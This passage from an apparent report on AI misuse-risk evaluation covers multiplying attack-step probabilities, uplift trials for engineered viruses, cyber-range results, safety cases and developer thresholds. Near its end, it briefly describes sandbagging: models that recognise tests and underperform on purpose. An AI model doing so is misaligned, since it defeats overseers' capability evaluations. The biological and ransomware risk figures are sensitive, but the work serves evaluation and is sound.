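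For the simulated experts and the AI of late 2025, 90% of the draws put the success rate between 0.4% and 15%, and the most common value was 1.6%. That this is lower than the 6.4% without AI doesn't show that AI made the gangs worse at their work, because the two figures are different statistics. The 6.4% is the product of the most likely value at each step, while the 1.6% is the most likely value of the product, which is normally lower when the steps are this uncertain. In most draws at least one step has a low success rate, and a few draws in which every step has a high one raise the mean. To measure uplift, the evaluator should run the simulation with and without AI and compare the same statistic from each, preferably the mean.

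The estimate of yearly harm is even more uncertain, ranging from $9 million to $1.7 billion in this scenario. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities.

### Dividing the uplift among the steps

If the five re-estimated steps are set to their values with AI and the other four keep their original values, the ransomware pathway's success rate rises from 6.4% to 10.4%, a factor of 1.6. To see how much each step contributed, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. The method switches the steps from their old values to their new ones in every possible order and averages the change each one makes.

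When the steps are multiplied together, logarithms can divide the total uplift among them in a way that doesn't depend on their order. Each step's share is the logarithm of its own uplift ratio divided by the logarithm of the total. Execution rises from 50% to 61%, a ratio of 1.22, so it accounts for 41% of the uplift (ln 1.22 ÷ ln 1.63). Initial access accounts for 20%, privilege escalation for 17%, lateral movement for 16% and impact for 6%. These shares use the most likely values and the researchers' charts use means, so the two may not match exactly.

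The same five steps have the largest influence across the nine scenarios, and they are exactly the five that the researchers asked about in the ransomware scenario. A step that nobody re-estimates can hardly show any uplift, so the ranking partly reflects the decision to skip steps that were already easy. Under the series model, skipping one such step is reasonable, because a step at 85% can improve by a factor of at most 1.18. But the four in the table could together raise the pathway's success rate by a factor of up to 1.7 (1.18 × 1.18 × 1.11 × 1.11).

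The researchers divided the estimated effect in the same way among the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the success rate and the damage. No factor dominated in every scenario, and attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor. An evaluation that measures only success rates would therefore miss much of the estimated effect.

Some contributions were negative. In the espionage scenario and in ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce expected harm. One reason the simulated experts gave, that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, is plausible. A flaw in the method also contributed. The baseline estimates had long, lopsided ranges, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the mean even where they saw no real change. Using the same estimators for both the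 baseline and the value with AI would remove most of this problem.

### From a laboratory trial to the chance of an epidemic

Righetti, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates how much a hypothetical trial result would change the yearly risk from individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. In the hypothetical trial, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory.

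His calculation uses six quantities for each type of person: how many there are, what share could make the virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. He drew on past cases, comparisons with other fields, forecasts and interviews.

| | Without AI (90% interval) | With AI (90% interval) |
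|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not specialists and Righetti thinks non-specialists are much less likely to try. He puts the yearly rate of attempts at about 0.3 per million for biologists with laboratory doctorates and 0.06 per million for science graduates who have AI. These rates change the estimate considerably, but a trial doesn't measure them.

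Much of the uncertainty is common to the estimates with and without AI, so the overlap between their intervals doesn't mean that AI could have no effect. Righetti puts the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic between 10% and 40%, whether or not the attacker used AI. If the true chance is 40% instead of 10%, both yearly risks are four times higher and their ratio is unchanged. An evaluator should calculate the ratio within each draw of the simulation and report an interval for it, since the ratio is usually known much more precisely than either risk.

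Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. This is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers could see Righetti's estimates when they gave their own.

Active Site's trial results suggest that AI was unlikely to give novices the threshold gain of ten percentage points, even with a virus that was probably simpler than influenza. The models of mid-2025 therefore very likely fell short of Righetti's first condition. An evaluator could also replace the assumed ten points in the calculation with the trial's whole confidence interval. This would estimate the risk from a particular generation of models and include the trial's uncertainty.

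### Two answers for one attack

Anterola and colleagues give two probabilities for an attack that takes over a company's network. They get 0.084 by multiplying the probabilities of the attack's phases, but their calculation of harm uses 0.60 because the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs. They describe both figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

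They do not mention the largest single cause, which is that they copied the phase probabilities from the "without AI" column of the ransomware table above. The 0.084 is therefore an estimate for people working without AI, while 0.60 is the success rate of an AI agent. They also left out two steps, discovery and command-and-control. Replacing the baseline values with the simulated experts' estimates for an AI that has mastered both benchmarks, and then removing whatever the range does not test, makes the figures more comparable.

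| Change, each added to the ones above it | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| As published | 8.4% |
| Restore the two missing steps | 6.4% |
| Use the values for a highly capable AI | 14% |
| Start inside the network, as the range does | 18% |
| Drop file encryption, which a network takeover does not need | 22% |
| Observed on the range | 60% |

The remaining gap is a little under threefold. Chance alone probably does not explain it, since an agent with a true success rate of 22% would complete six or more of ten runs only about 1% of the time.

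The simplicity of the range could explain much of the remaining gap between the predicted and observed completion rates. The experts gave execution a low estimate because antivirus software and monitoring can stop malicious code, but The Last Ones has no active defences. If execution succeeded 95% of the time there, the prediction would rise to 35%, which is compatible with six completions in ten. The range also guarantees that a path through the network exists, and lets the agent retry until its budget runs out. Gangs in the ransomware scenario attack many companies, some of which have no such path.

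Anterola and colleagues suggest instead that the gap arises because ransomware attacks and network takeovers have different bottlenecks. But when they varied the two phases that matter most on the range, the product stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, so different bottlenecks cannot account for a sevenfold gap. Ignoring correlation between phases would also make the prediction too low, but the published data are not enough to estimate by how much.

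Neither 0.084 nor 0.60 is a good estimate of how often AI-assisted attackers would succeed against real companies, because the first leaves out the AI and the second leaves out the defenders. The true figure for an AI as capable as Mythos Preview could easily lie between them.

Using 0.084 instead of 0.60 would lower the headline estimate of extra harm only from $68 billion a year to about $52 billion, even though 0.60 is about seven times as large. This is because most of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks to which the range result does not apply.

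The baseline success rate also conflicts with the phase probabilities, an inconsistency that is less visible but could matter more. The baseline assumes that half of 50,000 enterprise ransomware attempts a year succeed without AI, and that each success causes $4 million in damage, for a total of $100 billion. The phase probabilities put success without AI at 8.4%, which would require about 300,000 attempts to produce the same total. An AI-assisted success rate of 60% would be an uplift ratio of 1.2 with the 50% baseline, but about 7 with the 8.4% baseline. Evaluators can't determine which baseline is right by checking the total against known damage, because both can produce the same total.

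The calculation also counts only new attacks. It assumes that AI adds 5,000 ransomware attempts a year, of which 60% succeed, causing $12 billion in harm. But existing attackers can use AI too. If their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, their 50,000 attempts would produce another 5,000 successful attacks and $20 billion in harm.

### Estimating successes too rare to observe

When the attacker is an AI agent, an evaluator can measure the conditional probabilities instead of asking experts for them. In the milestone method, the evaluator marks several points along a task, runs the agent many times from each point with all earlier work done correctly, and records how often it reaches the next point. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of how often the agent would complete the whole task.

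Combining step results can give a more precise estimate than running the whole pathway on the same budget. An agent that passes each of four stages 32% of the time completes the task in about 1% of its runs. In 100 full runs, an evaluator would expect one completion and have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none. If a run of one stage costs a quarter as much as a full run, the same money buys 100 runs of every stage. Multiplying the four measured pass rates then gives an estimate with a typical error of about 30% of the true completion rate, compared with roughly 100% for the full runs.

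That precision comes with bias, and several of the biases make the agent look less capable than it is. An agent may finish without passing through the milestones, as happened on the Zero Energy range. If it completes a task by the expected route in 4% of runs and by some other route in 6%, its true rate is 10%, but the milestone method gives 4%. An agent that begins from a prepared starting point also lacks what it would have learned earlier, and averaging each stage separately leaves out the advantage that a good plan gives a run at every stage.

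The estimate can also be too high if the prepared starting points are cleaner than anything the agent would have produced. Which error is larger depends on the task. For capable agents that improvise, an estimate that is too low seems the greater danger, so an evaluator should not treat a milestone estimate of 1% as evidence that the true rate is below, for example, 5%.

The evaluator can reduce the bias by saving the state of the agent's own successful runs, including its notes, and starting later stages from those saved states. It also helps to count any run that reaches the final goal as a success, whatever its route. Measuring the remaining bias still requires full runs.

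### Checking the prediction against whole attempts

A modest number of end-to-end attempts can show whether a prediction built from step results is roughly right. The evaluator should write down the prediction before the attempts begin, and it should assume the same actors, starting point, time limit and defences. Anterola and colleagues' two figures differ in these conditions, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

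Ten attempts are enough to detect only large errors. For example, an evaluator might predict a completion rate of 10% and reject that prediction if three or more attempts succeed. If the true rate is 30%, the evaluator will catch the error 62% of the time. If the prediction is correct, the evaluator will wrongly reject it 7% of the time. With 20 attempts and a cutoff of five completions, those figures become 76% and 4%.

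One simple way to combine the prediction with the result is to treat the prediction as a number of earlier attempts. An evaluator who gives a 10% prediction the weight of ten attempts counts it as one success in ten. If four of ten real attempts then succeed, the combined estimate is five in 20, or 25%. The weight is a judgement about how far to trust the step estimates, and it should be small when those come only from experts.

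If the evaluator records how many end-to-end attempts reach each step and how many of those complete it, the counts can also show where a prediction went wrong. In Active Site's trial, such counts showed that the error came from the overlap between virus production and cloning.

When completions are rare, evaluators can pool several tests. Suppose step results predict completion rates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% for five agents, and each agent makes ten attempts. That implies about eight completions in total. If 15 occur, the step-based estimates are probably too low, even though no single agent's result would prove it. The evaluator can then adjust later predictions upwards for similar agents on similar pathways. The correction could be quite different for another kind of attack, or for people in a laboratory.

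This kind of check covers only the success rate. The number of attempts and the damage from each depend on what attackers choose to do, and only records of real incidents can test estimates of them. Such records exist for cybercrime, and Murray and colleagues point out that if losses stay flat after a forecast of ten times the damage, the mismatch should prompt a review. In biology, Anterola and colleagues note that sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to compare a forecast with.

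## Choosing what to measure for the decision at hand

Forecasting the harm from a model requires estimating how often people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, but many decisions need much less. A developer may only need to show that novices who use the model would still fail. A test of one step can sometimes show this, because failure at any required step stops the whole attack. Showing that novices would succeed is harder, because they have to get through every step.

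### Ruling a pathway out or in

A bottleneck test puts an upper limit on the pathway's success rate, provided novices have no way around the step and the test draws out the model's full ability. The evaluator doesn't need a baseline group, because the gain from AI cannot exceed the success rate with AI. If 3% of assisted novices complete the step, AI has added at most three percentage points to their chance of completing the pathway.

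Success at every step separately proves much less. Suppose evaluators know each step's success rate p and failure rate f, but not which people succeed at which steps. The pathway's success rate P can then lie anywhere in this range:

max(0, 1 − f₁ − f₂ − … − fₙ) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

If 80% of people pass each of five steps, the whole pathway could succeed anywhere from 0% to 80% of the time. The rate is 0% if every person fails exactly one step, and 80% if the same fifth of people fail all five. If 95% pass each step, the lowest possible rate is 75%. Separate tests can therefore show that a pathway is feasible only if nearly everyone passes each step. Even then, hidden flaws in people's own results can push the true rate below this minimum.

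### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use safety cases. An inability argument is a safety case based on the claim that a model is too weak to cause a given harm, even without safeguards.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out six premises for such an argument. A red team has identified ways to cause harm with the model, and the team is about as good at this as real users would be. The team has designed proxy tasks that any model capable of the harm could do. The model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training, here on examples of the tasks), and fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities. Finally, the model will remain incapable of the harm for as long as it is deployed.

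The argument needs all six premises to be true, so it is also a kind of series. If each has a 95% chance of being true given the others, there is a 74% chance that all six are. If any premise is false, the developer can no longer rely on the argument, though the model may still be safe.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to hacking. Its example claim is that a model cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The proxies are adequate only if failure on either set is enough to dismiss the risk.

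That condition can't be taken for granted, because an attacker may not need both skills. Many weaknesses become public long before every organization has fixed them, so a model that cannot find new ones could still help someone exploit old ones. Ready-made attack tools can also replace some of the skill needed for exploitation. An evaluator can use failure on one set of challenges as a rule-out only after showing that the attacker in question has no substitute for the skill those challenges test.

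*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and later ones will have to argue that dangerous capabilities won't lead to unacceptable harm. The leading models have already reached that later stage for simple network attacks, since several have completed whole cyber ranges. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assumes a model that gives real uplift, which safeguards have to contain. Inability arguments are still useful for weaker models and harder pathways.

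### How a rule-out can fail

A proxy task may be harder than the real step, so a model could fail it and still be able to help with an attack. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. A simple check is to give the proxy to people known to be able to do the real step. If most of them fail, the model's failure is weak evidence that it can't help with that step. The experienced biologists who tried the three tasks in *ABC-Bench* averaged a third or less on each, so a model's failure on tasks like those would tell evaluators little about its ability.

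An attacker may already have the skill the test participants lacked. Suppose a pathway has a design step and a laboratory step, and AI raises everyone's success rate at design from 10% to 50%. Novices complete the laboratory step 1% of the time, and trained biologists complete it 80% of the time. The novices' chance of completing both steps rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, while the biologists' rises from 8% to 40%. A test of novices would correctly rule out the pathway for novices but miss the gain of 32 percentage points for biologists.

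An attack by a novice can require more from the model than a similar attack by an expert, because the model has to supply everything the novice lacks. This is a problem for Goemans and colleagues' advice that developers test at least the "easiest" scenarios, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. Their advice assumes that a model unable to enable these scenarios is unlikely to enable anything worse. It is safer to follow if evaluators choose the easiest scenario separately for each type of actor.

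A step may also have more routes than the evaluator tested. Anterola and colleagues argue that attackers can obtain biological materials, and deliver a weapon, in several ways. Failing by one route therefore doesn't show that either step is impossible. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how interchangeable the routes are. They also expect laboratory automation and biological design tools to weaken barriers that are now mostly physical, so they consider any reassurance from those barriers temporary.

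Finally, people may find better ways to use the model, or a better model may appear. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may eventually get from it, but an inability argument requires an upper bound. Evaluators can narrow the gap by fine-tuning the model, giving it the best available tools, and improving their methods until further work brings little gain. Goemans and colleagues also suggest conservative cut-offs. For example, if a score of 50% on the proxy would be dangerous, a developer might act at 20%.

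The margin has to cover whatever could change before the next test. On The Last Ones, the best result rose from no completions in February 2026 to three in ten runs in April, so a rule-out based on the February result would have been out of date within two months. The margin should be larger for a downloadable model because the developer cannot withdraw it.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues were warning that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and might underperform in an uplift trial. One check is to fine-tune the model on successful examples, but this can miss an ability if the examples are poor.

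### What evidence would satisfy current thresholds

Developers' thresholds differ in how much of a pathway they cover. The table paraphrases OpenAI's framework from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from April 2026. The wording for the last two comes from the comparison by Anterola and colleagues.

| Threshold | What must be true | Evidence that could meet it | Evidence that could rule it out |
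|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Success on a defended cyber range, or on a test that joins finding and exploiting | Failure on both |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | The model enables novices to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | A laboratory trial with novices | Failure at a step that novices cannot avoid |
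| Google DeepMind, cyber and biology | Uplift leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Success rates with and without AI, plus estimates of attempts and damage | Success so rare that harm stays small for any plausible number of attempts |
| Anthropic, lower chemical and biological level | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it | Uplift at one important step on a literal reading, or on the whole pathway on a stricter one | Failure at an unavoidable step |
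| Anthropic, upper chemical and biological level | The model gives significant help to actors such as expert-backed teams with weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | Trials with experts, with the same ambiguity | Failure at a step that experts cannot complete without the model |

A model can reach OpenAI's High level for cyber by automating either whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, so it can qualify without ever completing a whole attack. To show that a model is below the level, an evaluator has to rule out both, and even that may not be enough. OpenAI introduces the two with the word "including", so other ways of removing a bottleneck might also count.

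*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that AI could massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. A cyber range that tests only AI agents would miss that boost. The word "including" in the definition allows OpenAI to count it, but nothing there clearly requires OpenAI to do so.

A model reaches OpenAI's next level, Critical, if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for its model Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the decision by describing the finding and exploiting of unknown flaws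 across many well-protected systems, so the decision seems to rest on two steps of an attack rather than a complete attack.

OpenAI made the August announcement without waiting for proof of the capability, because it could not rule it out. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI had used a similar standard in 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence. Trials are often inconclusive, so who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold.

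The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind's threshold requires the most evidence, because a capability test measures neither the number of attackers nor the damage. A model could meet OpenAI's High level by automating exploitation and still fall short of Google DeepMind's threshold if few attackers would use it. However, Google DeepMind does specify a baseline for its cyber threshold, a world without generative AI, while OpenAI fixes its biological baseline at the tools available in 2021. Both baselines exclude last year's models, which could otherwise make a new model look harmless by comparison.

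Anthropic's framework calls for a "compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe, but it doesn't name in advance the tests that would show a model has crossed a level. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that many models already give "significant help" on a literal reading of the upper level's wording. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed that level, and said it would probably revise the wording. Uplift at one step can therefore meet the threshold as worded without leading Anthropic to declare it crossed.

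According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its framework left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. In April, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones that month, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to it.

### A trigger that one success always sets off

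Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard for cyber, based on The Last Ones. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once the lower confidence bound on a model's completion rate exceeded zero. They use the lower bound so that the decision won't depend on one lucky run. The evaluator would fix the number of runs, the token budget and the agent's software in advance.

The bound cannot do this. Their method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, sets the lower bound L at the rate that would produce at least the observed number of completions 2.5% of the time. For one completion in n runs,

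1 − (1 − L)ⁿ = 0.025

L is above zero whenever there has been at least one completion, because a rate of zero would never produce one. With one completion in ten runs, L is 0.25%. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one completion", and whether a model triggers it depends heavily on luck and on the number of runs.

| True completion rate | Chance of triggering in 5 runs | In 10 runs | In 50 runs |
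|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99% |

Fixing the number of runs stops a developer from ending the test when the results suit it. But every developer would have to use the same number, or those that did fewer runs would face a more lenient standard.

One success can still be a sensible trigger because it proves that the model can complete the range, provided someone checks that it didn't result from a setup or scoring error. Anterola and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no rule because any particular rate would be harder to defend. They could keep that advantage by dropping the bound and requiring one verified completion in a fixed number of runs.

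To guard against chance, a rule would have to compare the lower bound with a rate above zero. For the lower bound to exceed 5%, a model would need at least three completions in ten runs. This rule avoids most false alarms, but a model with a true completion rate of 20% would trigger it only 32% of the time. It suits a regulator who requires proof of danger before imposing safeguards. A more cautious regulator could instead require proof of safety, imposing safeguards unless the upper bound was below 5%, which takes 72 runs without a completion.

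The same problem affects cut-offs for uplift ratios. Before its trials with experts, Anthropic set a ratio of 2 as a warning sign, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. If a model's true ratio is exactly 2, about half of trials will give a result below 2, so a ratio just under the cut-off doesn't show that the model is safe. For that, the upper end of the confidence interval would have to be below 2, and Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic reported no interval.

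For biology, Anterola and colleagues only specify a future trigger, because nobody has the data to apply it. The trigger would have two conditions. First, the 90th percentile of the pathway's simulated uplift ratio would have to exceed a preset level, such as 2. Taken literally, this is cautious, because it can be met when only a tenth of the simulations exceed that level. Second, the uplift would have to be concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery, because they argue that gains at steps limited mainly by information don't change the pathway's success rate. That argument contradicts their own product formula, in which doubling the success rate at any step doubles it for the pathway. Gains at information steps would matter little only if nearly all attackers already completed those steps without AI, and a model's perfect score on a written test does not show that.

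### How many people a test needs

When a trial compares people with and without AI, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate without AI, q is the rate with it, and m is their average. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level.

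| Success without AI | People per group to detect a doubling | To detect a 1.5-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42 | 163 |
| 10% | 199 | 686 |
| 5% | 435 | 1,471 |
| 1% | 2,319 | about 7,750 |

Suppose people succeed at one step 30% of the time and complete the whole pathway 5% of the time. If AI doubles the success rate at that step and changes nothing else, it also doubles the completion rate for the pathway. An evaluator needs 84 participants to detect the change by measuring the step, but 870 to detect it by measuring the whole pathway. The trial by Hong and colleagues, where completing the pathway was about as rare, had only 153 participants.

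Active Site's trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, 84 people would cost about $1 million and 870 about $11 million. The comparison is crude because much of the cost is fixed and a single step takes less time than a whole pathway. The step trial would cost less, but it cannot show whether the extra successes lead to completed pathways.

Ruling out a gain above a cut-off can take fewer people. If none of 75 novices with AI completes a required step, the upper bound on their success rate is 4.8%. That would be enough for a developer whose cut-off is a gain of five percentage points, even without a baseline group.

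For AI agents, the costs are very different. At AISI's price of $85 a run, 870 full attempts on The Last Ones would cost about $74,000. An evaluator who already has a suitable range should usually start with whole attempts and test separate steps only to find out why the agent fails. The procedure below is for pathways where people do much of the work, or where whole attempts are too expensive or dangerous to repeat often.

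### A staged procedure, applied to an invented pathway

Before testing, the evaluator should write down the decision, the type of actor, the cut-off, and what will happen if the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a developer might promise to apply stronger safeguards unless the evidence shows that AI adds less than five percentage points to novices' chance of completing a four-step pathway.

The first stage is a cheap screen in which twenty novices, half of them with AI, try a harmless proxy for every step, starting each one from a prepared point.

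| Step | Passed without AI | Passed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Second | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Third | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Fourth | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Product of the rates | 10.8% | 21.6% |

If nobody with AI had passed one of the steps, the evaluator would test that step with at least 75 novices, the best available tools and realistic time to retry. If none of them succeeded, that would rule out a five-point gain for these novices, provided they had no other route. Here, the lowest success rate with AI is 50%, so no step comes close to ruling out the pathway. The third step was the bottleneck without AI, and AI seems to help there, but the difference between three and six people passing could easily be chance.

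The second stage measures the third step properly, with 50 new people in each group. Fifteen pass without AI and 30 pass with it, so AI has doubled the success rate at this step from 30% to 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 11 to 49 percentage points. If nothing else changes, success on the whole pathway also doubles, a gain of 10.8 percentage points.

In the third stage, the evaluator tests whether people's results from one step are good enough for the next. The 45 people who passed the third step, 15 without AI and 30 with it, try the fourth step twice in random order, once with prepared material and once with their own results. With prepared material, about half of each group passes. With their own results, seven of the 15 people without AI pass, but only eight of the 30 with AI. Many of the AI-assisted results seem to have passed the third step's test despite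 a flaw that made the fourth step fail.

Using these rates, the evaluator predicts that 10.1% of novices will complete the pathway without AI and 11.5% with it. The expected gain has fallen from 10.8 percentage points to 1.4. But eight successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate as high as 46%, which would put the gain at nearly ten points, so the developer cannot yet show that the gain is below five points.

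The fourth stage is a set of end-to-end attempts, which are worth running only because no single step has ruled out the pathway. Out of 100 new people in each group, 10 finish without AI and 14 finish with it, a gain of four percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of about five to a gain of 13. This result is compatible with both the optimistic and the pessimistic prediction.

The developer therefore applies the safeguards, because it promised to do so unless it could show that the gain was below five points. If it had promised to act only on proof of a gain of five points or more, it would have done nothing in response to the same data. The step results also suggest concentrating the safeguards on requests for help with the third step.

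To reduce the uncertainty, the evaluator should test the join before the fourth step again before running a larger end-to-end trial. The two predictions differ mainly in whether AI-assisted results pass that step about 27% or 50% of the time. About 70 attempts with AI-assisted results and 70 with prepared material would probably be enough to distinguish these rates. The other two joins also need testing, since a flaw from the first step could surface at the third.

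The last stage is to repeat the tests when the model changes. OpenAI's framework has two tiers: automated tests for every covered model, and "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, when its safety group wants more evidence. The cut-off for the automated tests should be low, because a false alarm only leads to more testing, while testing may stop if they miss a danger.

The quick tests also need to cover the joins between steps. In the invented pathway, a new model might pass the third step no more often than the old one but stop producing the hidden flaws. The expected gain would rise from 1.4 points to nearly 11, but separate tests of the four steps would show no change.
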